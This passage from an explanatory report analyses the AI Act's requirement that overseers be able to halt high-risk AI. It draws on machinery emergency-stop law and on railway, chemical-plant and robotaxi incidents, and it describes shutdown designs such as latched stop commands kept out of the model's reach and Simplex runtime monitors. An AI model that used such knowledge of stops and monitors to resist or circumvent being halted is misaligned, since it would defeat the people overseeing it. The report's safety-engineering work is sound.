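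The AI Act has no such categories, and "come to a halt" is broad enough to cover all three. For software, the nearest thing to power is permission to read data, send messages or change records. Our ranking program could lose its permissions partway through an application (like category 0) or after finishing the current one (like category 1). It could also pause and keep them all (like category 2), but a recruiter who has just seen the program discriminate should not have to rely on that.

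### The emergency stop rule in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Section 1.2.4.3 of its Annex III requires machinery to have one or more emergency stop devices to avert "actual or impending danger". People must be able to see, recognise and reach these devices quickly. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements, such as opening a machine's rollers. The rules on latching and restarting match those in ISO 13850. When machines work together, a stop control must also be able to stop related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running.

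Two kinds of machinery are exempt. The first is portable machinery that people hold or guide by hand. The second is machinery where an emergency stop device "would not lessen the risk", either because the machine would stop no sooner or because the device would not make possible the special measures that the risk calls for.

The second exemption excuses the manufacturer only from fitting an extra device. The European Commission, commenting on the near-identical rule in the old directive, explains that the emergency stop is compared with the machine's normal stop control. If a large rotating machine cannot stop faster than normal without tipping over or breaking apart, a second button adds nothing. The machine still needs its normal stop, which must then be easy to identify and reach, even for people who do not know the machine.

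The AI Act's "appropriate and proportionate" is a much looser test than the machinery exemption. An engineer can largely settle whether a machine is exempt by measuring how long each kind of stop takes and checking what else it does. Proportionality under Article 14 also depends on the system's autonomy and context of use, and lawyers can argue about how much weight each deserves. An exempt machine still has its normal stop, but an AI system might have none if its provider successfully argued that a stop was disproportionate.

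This comparison supports a strict reading of the proportionality wording. A provider may have good reason not to build an abrupt stop into software that pays benefits, but that does not justify leaving out a slower stop that first hands the payments to a fallback. Machinery law has separate rules for emergency stops and normal stops, and Article 14(4)(e) is in some ways closer to the rule on normal stops, which requires every machine to have a control that can bring it "safely to a complete stop". Article 14(4)(e) similarly requires a safe halt, not the fastest possible one. The two laws are separate, though, so a court would not have to accept the analogy.

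The Machinery Regulation also uses the term "safe state", in its rules on autonomous mobile machinery such as self-driving warehouse trucks. A remote supervisor of such a machine may only stop it, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state", and must be able to see, directly or indirectly, where it is moving and working. The regulation doesn't define "safe state" either, but its wording suggests that safety depends partly on where the machine is. A truck that has stopped across a fire exit, for example, may need to be moved.

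### Why the emergency stop is only a supplement

The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stop devices to back up other safeguards, not replace them. The European Commission writes in its guide that the emergency stop "does not itself provide protection". It works only if somebody notices the danger, understands it and reaches the button in time. A fixed guard, by contrast, keeps sleeves out of a machine's rollers even when nobody is watching.

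Another common safeguard is the light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, covers how far from the danger such a device must be. The formula in its older form is:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard, and *K* is the speed at which a person approaches. *T* is the total stopping time, from when the person breaks a beam until the danger has ended. *C* is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the beams before the curtain detects it.

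Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the approach speed *K* as 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving arm. If a saw takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a walking person covers 1,600 × 0.4 = 640 millimetres in that time. If a hand can also reach 130 millimetres through the beams of a light curtain before the curtain reacts, the curtain has to be at least 640 + 130 = 770 millimetres from the blade.

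The 2024 edition expresses this as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*. The reaching distance *D*DS was previously called *C*, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, and *Z* covers additional factors such as measurement uncertainty or weakening brakes. Pilz adds that a manufacturer who measures *T* has to use the highest of ten measurements.

The formula is not for emergency stop buttons, but the same arithmetic shows why a button is a poor first safeguard. Suppose a colleague needs 1.5 seconds to see somebody walking towards the saw and hit the button. The person covers 2,400 millimetres in that time and another 640 while the saw stops, more than three metres in total. The colleague may also take longer to react, or not be looking at all. *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (European Commission, 2015) accordingly classes light curtains, pressure mats and laser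 scanners as protective devices, not emergency stops. A machine that has one of them still needs the button unless an exemption applies.

The AI Act leads to a similar order of priorities, although it never calls the stop a backup. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A company that sells a badly tested ranking program therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the recruiter could have switched it off.

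### What carries over to AI

The priority of the stop command carries over well. In the recruitment example, the recruiter's command should override the scheduler that starts the next batch and the function that retries failed jobs. The exception for other protective functions is just as useful, because stopping the ranking should not stop the log of what went wrong or the page where rejected candidates can ask for a review.

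Latching is easy to overlook in software. Many servers automatically restart a program that ends, often within seconds, because an unplanned ending is usually a crash. An automatic restart would undo the recruiter's stop. The system should store the stop command where the ranking program cannot change it, and the restart service should check for it before restarting the program. The command also has to survive a reboot. Machinery law has an equivalent rule that neither a power failure nor the return of power may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command.

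Restarting should take two deliberate steps, one to lift the stop and another to start the program. Under the first edition of ISO 13850, if the person resetting a pull rope cannot see its whole length, the instructions should include inspecting the machinery along the rope and finding out why somebody pulled it before resetting it. Similarly, whoever lifts the stop on the ranking program should first find out why the recruiter used it. Otherwise the program might start ranking older applicants near the bottom again.

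Independence from normal control can also be borrowed, though the rules for machines require full independence only in special cases. The first edition of ISO 13850 counts contactors, valves and brakes as emergency stop equipment even if the machine also uses them in normal operation. By contrast, where safety requires it, self-propelled machinery must have a separate emergency control that can slow and stop it if the main device fails.

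For AI, the most important requirement is that the stop command does not have to pass through the model. If someone types "please stop" into a chat window, the AI system has to interpret the request and carry it out. Revoking the system's database password cuts off its access to the database however it responds to the request. This can be done in the same database the system uses every day, just as an emergency stop can use a machine's ordinary contactor. The provider has to determine by testing how reliable each part must be.

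Machinery law also requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time. A software provider could copy this by giving the program permissions that expire every hour unless a separate service renews them. The program would then lose its access if the connection to the overseer failed. This only suits systems that are safe to stop, so the benefits program from the previous section would need a fallback first.

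Even the distance formula has a rough equivalent. Dividing both sides by *K* turns the distance into time, so the harm must take longer to arrive than the stop takes to work. A software provider can often create that time by delaying the output. Suppose the ranking program produces 60 rejection letters an hour and the recruiter needs ten minutes to halt it after spotting a problem. Ten more letters go out in those ten minutes. If the mail system holds each letter for an hour, the recruiter can cancel all ten, along with about fifty earlier ones.

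### What does not carry over

A machine has a physical boundary, so engineers can draw the section that a button controls, which ISO calls its span of control, and put a fence round it. Software has no such obvious boundary. The ranking program may have sent its scores to a spreadsheet that branch managers continue to use after the program has stopped. Perez makes the same point about AI agents, whose activity may continue elsewhere after a stop in one place. The provider can still write down what the stop covers, and probably should, but nobody will be able to check the list by physical inspection.

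Most harm from machines comes from energy, so cutting off the supply usually ends the danger, except in cases such as raised loads and pressurised tanks. Decision software causes harm through what people and other programs do with its output. Cutting the power to a credit-scoring server prevents new scores, but a bank may keep refusing loans because of the old ones.

The danger from a machine is also usually visible. Anyone who sees a sleeve between two rollers understands the problem, so designers can put a button within reach of everybody nearby, as on an escalator. Age discrimination by a program that ranks job applications, however, only shows up in statistics on hundreds of them, and the people it harms don't see the other candidates' results. If the recruiter needs two working weeks to notice the pattern, the program will have written 4,800 letters by then, at 60 an hour for eight hours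 a day. Holding each letter for an hour would barely help. Audits before and during use have to be the main protection against slow, hidden harms of this kind.

For the same reason, the principle that the person pressing the button need not consider the effects applies only partly to AI. It is a good aim, because an overseer who fears the consequences will hesitate, but it requires the designer to have foreseen every situation in which somebody might press stop. A designer can do that for two rollers, but the provider of software that a hundred welfare offices connect to their own payment systems would need each office's help.

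### Why Article 14 no longer applies to machinery directly

Machinery law, which has the most developed rules on stop buttons, will soon have to incorporate the AI Act's stop button requirement too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few provisions of the Act still apply to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a Section B product, and Article 14 is not one of them. Annex III systems are unaffected, so a warehouse program that assigns tasks to workers based on their past behaviour stays under Article 14, even if the tasks involve robots.

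The Commission must now write the missing requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either asks for an extension.

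In the meantime, machines still need emergency stops, under the old directive until 20 January 2027 and under the Machinery Regulation from then on. Until there are equivalents for machinery, manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards or common specifications written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them counts as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. This helps little because the AI Act's standard on human oversight is still a draft. The move has not created a gap so far, since Article 14 does not yet apply to any high-risk system.

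The main argument for the move is that it avoids two overlapping sets of rules. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), which concerns Northern Ireland, the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects companies to need only one set of tests, documents and assessments. It also expects few machines to meet the high-risk threshold for now, so the practical effect may be small at first.

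There is a good case for the sectoral approach to the stop function, because the machinery rules are more precise than Article 14(4)(e). For example, Article 14 is vague about what must happen when a supervisor switches off an AI vision system that slows a robot down if somebody comes near. Under the Machinery Regulation, protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, so the robot must also stop unless another safeguard takes over.

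There are also arguments against the move. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union itself describes the AI Act as addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and as complementing product law without duplicating it. If that is right, the overlap was smaller than the case for moving machinery suggests. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk organisation, cautions that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. It also depends on whether the Commission adopts them on time. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 14 would have applied to it automatically from the postponed date of 2 August 2028. Now, if a delegated act is late, high-risk AI in machinery would have no equivalent requirement in the meantime.

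Two protections could also be lost when the Commission carries the AI Act's requirements over to the Machinery Regulation. First, the delegated acts will add "health and safety requirements", while Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. This difference matters little for a robot arm, but more for a vision system that recognises some groups of people less reliably than others. Second, the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26, which obliges deployers to appoint competent overseers and to suspend a system in some cases. Employers have other duties under workplace safety law, but the specific duty to use the stop would no longer come from the AI Act. The first problem is easier to solve, because the Commission can mention fundamental rights in the delegated acts when it transposes the purpose of human oversight. The second may need another change in the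 law, since Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design and build machines, not how employers use them.

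## When is stopping itself dangerous?

An emergency stop is based on the assumption that a machine does less harm stopped than running. This is nearly always true of rollers and saws, but sometimes isn't true of a chemical reactor, a parked oil train or a fleet of driverless taxis.

Stopping an AI system can hurt people while it shuts down, or leave equipment in a condition that becomes dangerous later. It can also deprive people of something they needed the system to do, or disrupt other systems that were working normally. One stop may cause several of these problems at once, but their remedies differ.

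### Harm during the transition

A running chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material. Perez explains that cutting the power or shutting a valve without regard to what is in the vessel may cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. If two liquids give off heat as they combine, for example, the operators should close the feed first, keep the stirrer and cooling water running until the reaction dies down, then release the pressure, and cut the power last. A switch that cut everything at once would leave the liquid already in the vessel reacting, with nothing to carry the heat away.

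Plant designers fix the order of shutdown steps in advance and leave much of the work to an automatic system of sensors, logic and shutdown valves. Relief valves and physical containment provide protection if the shutdown fails. The automatic system can shut a plant down safely even when nobody intended to stop it. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally put the controllers into their safe state, which shut down the process. Under American law, a court that halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger must let the employer wind down "in a safe and orderly manner".

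A gradual stop can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then tried to pull over with her underneath. She survived, but the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

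General Motors commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position, so it drove on instead of making an emergency stop. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after the impact that the car had moved again.

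Pulling over is normally safer for a robotaxi than stopping in a traffic lane, where other vehicles may hit it. But the manoeuvre depends on accurate information about the car's surroundings, which is least reliable just after a collision. A more cautious design would keep the car still after any impact whose cause the system cannot identify, until a person has checked the camera images. The car would then block a lane for a few minutes after many harmless bumps, but that seems better than risking moving it with somebody underneath.

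### The condition left behind

The worst of these accidents began with a shutdown that followed the rules. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes how, late on 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, with 72 tank cars holding 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The engineer set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running. Its compressor supplied air to the train's air brakes.

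Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train, but the engineer tested them with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so the test did not reveal that they were too weak. The company's rules required at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length, and the investigators concluded that this one needed between 17 and 26.

Then the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put the fire out with the emergency fuel cut-off and switched off the electrical breakers to remove a possible source of ignition. Both steps followed railway instructions, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. But with the engine off, the compressor stopped, and air leaked out of the brakes at about one pound per square inch per minute. Shortly before one in the morning the brakes could no longer hold the train. It rolled about seven miles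 down to the town of Lac-Mégantic, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

As a fail-safe, valves on each car were meant to apply that car's brakes automatically when the pressure in the brake pipe dropped. This leak was so slow and steady that the valves never applied the brakes.

Shutting down the engine was a sensible response to the fire, but nobody at the scene worked out what else the engine had been doing. The railway had sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives. The train looked safe for a while, like the casting hanging from a leaking suction cup in the earlier robot example. The investigators list 18 causes and contributing factors, so the shutdown alone does not explain the disaster. According to Perez, regulators responded by tightening the rules for securing a train that has already stopped.

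Other processes can depend on software in the same hidden way. A program that schedules hospital beds may also, as a side effect, trigger the nightly backup of patient records. Before treating "off" as a safe state, a provider should list everything that relies on the system, including anything that relies on its side effects.

### Loss of a needed service

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation (Reuters, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries.

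A car on an elevated road needs to take its passengers somewhere they can get out safely before it stops. Some passengers in Wuhan whose cars stopped on such roads got out in the middle of traffic.

The London Underground designed its passenger alarm to avoid dangerous stops. Pulling the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. If there is smoke on board, stopping in a tunnel keeps passengers in the smoke, so it is usually better to keep going for another minute or two.

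Under this arrangement, passengers may leave the train themselves if they think the alarm has failed. Perez describes two cases from the reports of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. In 2013 a motor fault at Holland Park station filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out between the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off a train that was partly in the tunnel. The alarm worked as designed both times, but nobody told the passengers that the driver had received it. An AI system that needs time to stop should therefore confirm the command at once and show how long the rest of the shutdown will take. Otherwise the overseer may assume the stop has failed and cut the power.

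Stopping software can also cut off people who had nothing to do with the reason for the stop. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez writes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Those who lost access included cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers that Anthropic had given Mythos for protective work. Access came back in stages, the last on 1 July.

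### Effects on other systems

A stop that is harmless when one system makes it can cause trouble when hundreds of systems stop together. On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its robotaxis operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The company says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

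From about 5 p.m., the requests were far above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Backlogs like this build up quickly. If the staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, the queue grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait at its junction for twelve minutes.

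Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some caused by ordinary congestion. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the cars mostly coped and that a small share of long waits was enough to worsen already bad conditions that evening.

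First responders had to move at least two of the cars by hand. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency vehicles in an earthquake or a fire. Stanford CIS noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in help requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

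On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Five days later, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that the US road safety regulator had found a "pattern" of such interference and wanted manufacturers to solve it. A company that tests its stop on one car at a time will not discover this kind of problem.

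### How likely must a fault be to justify a stop?

Since stopping can do harm, an overseer should not stop a system at the faintest suspicion. Let *p* be the probability that the system has a dangerous fault. The overseer should stop it if:

*p* × harm of continuing with the fault > harm of stopping

The threshold for *p* is therefore the harm of stopping divided by the harm of continuing with a fault. If continuing with a fault causes 100 units of harm and stopping causes 5, the threshold is 5/100, or 5%. At a probability of 3%, continuing causes 3 units of harm on average and is the better choice. At 10%, it causes 10, and the overseer should stop the system. An overseer who stops the system whenever the probability is just above 5% will find no fault about nineteen times out of twenty, even though each stop was the right decision.

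The rule assumes that a stop prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, because the rest can no longer be avoided, stopping saves 50 instead of 100 and the threshold rises to 10%.

The hard part is estimating *p*. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of dangerous faults and also goes off in 2% of the checks on a sound system. How much it tells the overseer depends on how common faults are in the first place:

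| Checks in which there really is a fault | Probability of a fault once the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |

With a threshold of 5%, the overseer should carry on if faults occur in one check in 1,000 and stop if they occur in one in 500. Hardly anyone knows the fault rate of a newly updated AI system precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

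People under pressure also tend to assume an alarm has its usual cause. Early one morning in November 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. According to the official investigation, which Perez quotes, the operators blamed a long-standing problem with condensate, which staff believed was mostly water. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

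The simple rule also leaves out the option of checking first. Suppose *p* is 8% and a one-minute check would settle the question. Stopping at once causes 5 units of harm. If a faulty system does 10 units of harm in that minute, checking first causes 0.08 × (10 + 5) = 1.2 units on average, so the overseer should check. If it can do all 100 in that minute, checking first causes at least 8 units on average, and she should stop immediately. The right choice therefore depends on how fast the harm would occur, which she probably doesn't know in an unfamiliar situation.

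The harm of stopping also depends on how many systems stop and when. One robotaxi waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but a few hundred can block a district. Stopping the benefits system from the earlier example does little harm on the 3rd of the month, just after the payments have gone out, but much more on the 28th, when the next payments are almost due.

An overseer cannot make these calculations in the middle of an incident, so the provider should make them beforehand. In process plants, technical standards and operating licences set the shutdown thresholds in advance. An AI provider could likewise specify which readings call for an immediate stop, which call for a check, and how these rules change with the date or the number of units running. The provider can also make stopping less harmful, for instance by letting the system continue with fewer functions. If that cuts the harm of stopping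 from 5 to 1, the threshold for stopping falls to 1%, and the overseer can act on a much weaker suspicion.

### What the Act requires when no immediate halt is safe

Suppose an AI system adjusts the valves that keep the pressure in a city's gas network within safe limits, and is high-risk because it is a safety component. If it stopped abruptly, the pressure could rise too high, or fall so low that the flames in thousands of boilers go out. Handing over to conventional pressure regulators would take ten minutes. The AI Act has no special rule for such a system, so the provider has to rely on the general wording of Article 14(4)(e).

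The words "come to a halt in a safe state" offer the most natural solution because they leave time for a handover. The provider must then build that handover and ensure that the system cannot cancel it once the overseer has pressed the button. An open-ended wind-down would make the stop meaningless, so the provider should also set a time limit and decide what happens if the handover stalls.

Instead of a stop button, a provider could rely on the words "similar procedure" and write a routine in which control-room staff switch the network to manual regulation, district by district. This could comply if trained staff are on duty whenever the system runs. A procedure that only lets staff ask the provider to stop the system would not be enough. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to stop it, just as an Underground driver who receives an alarm between stations can brake the train.

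The provider can hardly rely on proportionality to avoid building a stop, since a safe halt exists and the final Act dropped Parliament's proposed exception for harmful interference. Proportionality is more useful for deciding how much the provider must spend on improving the halt, such as whether it must install extra regulators to shorten the handover to one minute.

The Act's demands are less clear when nothing else can do the AI system's work, because then even a slow halt is unsafe. Read strictly, point (e) would keep such a system off the market until someone builds a fallback. That seems right for most products, since the system could also fail by itself. If it ran a city's gas supply, for example, the city would then have no gas and no plan. Systems with no safe way to stop are probably rare, since even a plane in flight, which is about as hard to stop as anything, can land. When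 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

The purpose clause in Article 14(2) is not limited to risks to the system's own users, so an ambulance stuck behind a stopped delivery robot should matter as much as the robot's cargo. Point (e) might seem to exclude effects on other systems, because it refers only to the state of "the system". A provider that can halt every unit at once ought to consider the effects of doing so.

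### California's infrastructure clause

*SB 1047*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, explicitly addressed the harm of stopping. It would have required developers of very large AI models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the model's training and the operation of the model and all derivatives under their control. When enacting a shutdown, they would have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. They would also have had to describe in a written protocol, before training began, the conditions under which they would shut the model down.

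The bill was more explicit than the AI Act but required less. A developer could have complied by considering the effect on a hospital and then cutting it off anyway, whereas Article 14 requires the halt to end in a safe state. The bill's clause covered only infrastructure, so a shutdown that left job applicants or benefit claimants stranded would not have triggered it. The clause also applied only to developers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using for its models, but they had no duty to consider infrastructure, even though they are less likely than developers to know what those models control.

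A more recent American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would give developers options narrower than a full shutdown. It lists four measures: stopping a model's output, ending access to it, suspending one pattern of use, and shutting the system down. But Perez notes that it sets no order for applying them.

The European Commission could still borrow the Californian idea for its guidelines on Article 14 by asking providers to record in advance which outside services a halt would disrupt and whom to warn before the system stops. For the gas network, the record would include the hospitals and power stations that burn the gas. The ten-minute handover would give them time to switch to another fuel.

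## How can a system reduce its functions instead of switching off?

When somebody stops the AI in the gas network from the previous section, conventional regulators take over, and the city keeps its heating but loses the AI's fine adjustments. Engineers call this kind of planned reduction graceful degradation. The provider decides in advance which functions the system drops first, what triggers each reduction, and how the overseer finds out.

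### Four steps from full function to a halt

For the gas network, the plan might look like this:

| Step | What triggers it | What the city loses | How the overseer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full function: the AI sets all the valves | Normal conditions | Nothing | Status display |
| Restricted function: the AI may only make small, slow changes | Two sensors disagree, or demand is unlike anything in the training data | Some efficiency | A message naming the lost function and the reason |
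| Simple fallback: conventional regulators hold a fixed pressure | Pressure nears its limit, the AI stops responding, or the overseer presses stop | Any preparation for peaks in demand | An alarm that somebody has to acknowledge |
| Halt: the section valves close | A large leak, or the regulators fail too | The gas supply | An alarm, and calls to hospitals and power stations |

The stop button should let the overseer skip the intermediate steps and go straight to the fallback, because someone who distrusts the AI does not want a restricted version of it.

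Reducing a system's functions is dangerous if nobody notices. Control room staff learn very little from the words "restricted mode" on a screen. A message such as "the AI no longer prepares for the morning peak, check pressures at 6 a.m." makes clear what they now have to do themselves. Some reductions also need a time limit. For example, fixed regulators may be adequate for weeks in July but not through a cold morning in January.

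### The Simplex architecture

Something other than the AI should decide when the AI may no longer control the valves. The best-known solution is the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, credits it to a 2001 publication by Sha. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). "Runtime assurance" is a common name for this approach, which engineers also use in flight control and spacecraft.

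In the gas network, it would work like this:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as opening a valve by 3%.
2. The monitor calculates the worst that could happen before its next check if the command went through.
3. If the fallback could still rescue the situation at that point, the command goes to the valve.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the command and hands control to the fallback.
5. The AI gets control back only when conditions are well inside the safe range and, after a human stop, only when a person allows it.

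The third step is the most important. In the notation used earlier, *H* is the set of hazardous conditions and *S* is a set of safe ones that the process will not leave by itself. Let *R* be the set of conditions from which the fallback can still bring the process into *S* without passing through *H*. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the process is still in *R*, because switching after the process reaches *H* is too late.

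Suppose a faulty AI can raise the pressure by at most 2% of the permitted limit per minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the handover takes ten minutes. In the worst case, the pressure keeps rising for one minute before the monitor notices and for another ten during the handover. The monitor therefore has to switch at:

100% − 2% × (1 + 10) = 78% of the limit

If extra regulators shorten the handover to one minute, the threshold rises to 100% − 2% × (1 + 1) = 96%, which gives the AI much more room to work in. With a slow fallback, the AI has to stay further from the limit even on ordinary days.

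The monitor also needs a gap between the threshold for taking control away and the threshold for giving it back. If these were 78% and 77.9%, control could switch back and forth repeatedly. A provider might require the pressure to stay below 70% for half an hour before the monitor gives control back.

The overseer's stop button should operate the same switch, and the monitor should not be able to block the command. Each automatic switchover then also tests most of the equipment that a human stop relies on.

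### Learned controllers

This design suits AI because nobody has to prove that the AI is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of design and testing can guarantee that a learning system will meet only situations its developers anticipated. It proposes using the results of design and testing during operation, with test failures helping to set the monitor's thresholds and verification supplying the limits that the monitor enforces.

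*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes two newer versions of the Simplex architecture. The Neural Simplex Architecture uses a neural network as the high-performance controller and a verified controller as backup. In the Distributed Simplex Architecture, each of several agents has its own safeguard, and the safety of the whole system follows from how the safeguards interact. Whether the whole system is safe also depends on what "safety" covers, since safeguards that make each agent cautious can still cause problems for others. In San Francisco, Waymo cars that waited as a precaution at junctions where the traffic lights were out collectively held up traffic.

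Many providers build on a model whose inner workings they cannot inspect. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that researchers have extended Simplex to such "black-box" controllers. The paper itself concerns a related technique, in which a second neural network serves as evidence that the controller is safe. That evidence is reliable only if the second network is correct, so the paper proposes verifying it while the system runs. A pressure limit and a mechanical regulator are much easier to trust, and where they are enough, a provider has little reason to use anything more complex.

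*GURU* applies the pattern to AI agents. The agents propose solutions, conventional validated software acts as the safe tier, and explicit rules determine which is used. This works for engineering calculations because validated software for them already exists. A simple, verified version of a recruiter is harder to define. Simplex also needs a boundary that the monitor can measure in time, such as a limit on gas pressure, and there is no such boundary for the age discrimination in our ranking program.

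### Backup and fail-safe plans under Article 15(4)

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Because of the two "may"s, a fallback is one way to comply but is not mandatory. A provider without one has to show that its system is resilient enough by other means.

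The Act's preamble explains fail-safe plans but not backup plans. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page reproduces the passage, which describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. The Simplex monitor does something similar. A backup plan, in the ordinary sense, keeps the work going, so the gas network's regulators would count as the backup.

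In its guide to robustness, AESIA says the system should alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if none of them responds within a period established as safe. For the gas network, "shut down" would have to mean handing control to the regulators. AESIA also expects deployers to know the backup and fail-safe plans and to train staff to apply them.

In one of AESIA's examples, a program that helps the police detect false complaints runs in several data centres, so that a failure in one does not interrupt the service. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but if the program has learned to dismiss genuine complaints from one group of people, every copy will do so. *GURU* describes the same problem in nuclear plants, where the main concern with digital controls is a software fault common to all identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. A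 second copy of the AI is therefore a poor fallback for Article 14, because an overseer who presses stop over something the AI has learned needs a fallback that has not learned the same thing.

### How an automated car hands over and stops

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, but the rules for automated driving are far more specific than Article 14 about how to shut a system down gradually. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its own speed on motorway-type roads. The original version allowed this at up to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments raises the limit to 130 km/h. The driver can do other things but has to take over on request.

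Suppose a car is doing 130 km/h when it reaches roadworks where the lane markings have disappeared:

1. The system issues a "transition demand", a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. If the driver was watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops.
2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down but should not normally come to a standstill yet.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more insistent and includes a vibration or a jolt.
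4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure it can begin at once.
5. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s². It stops wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.
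6. The system switches itself off. The car does not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

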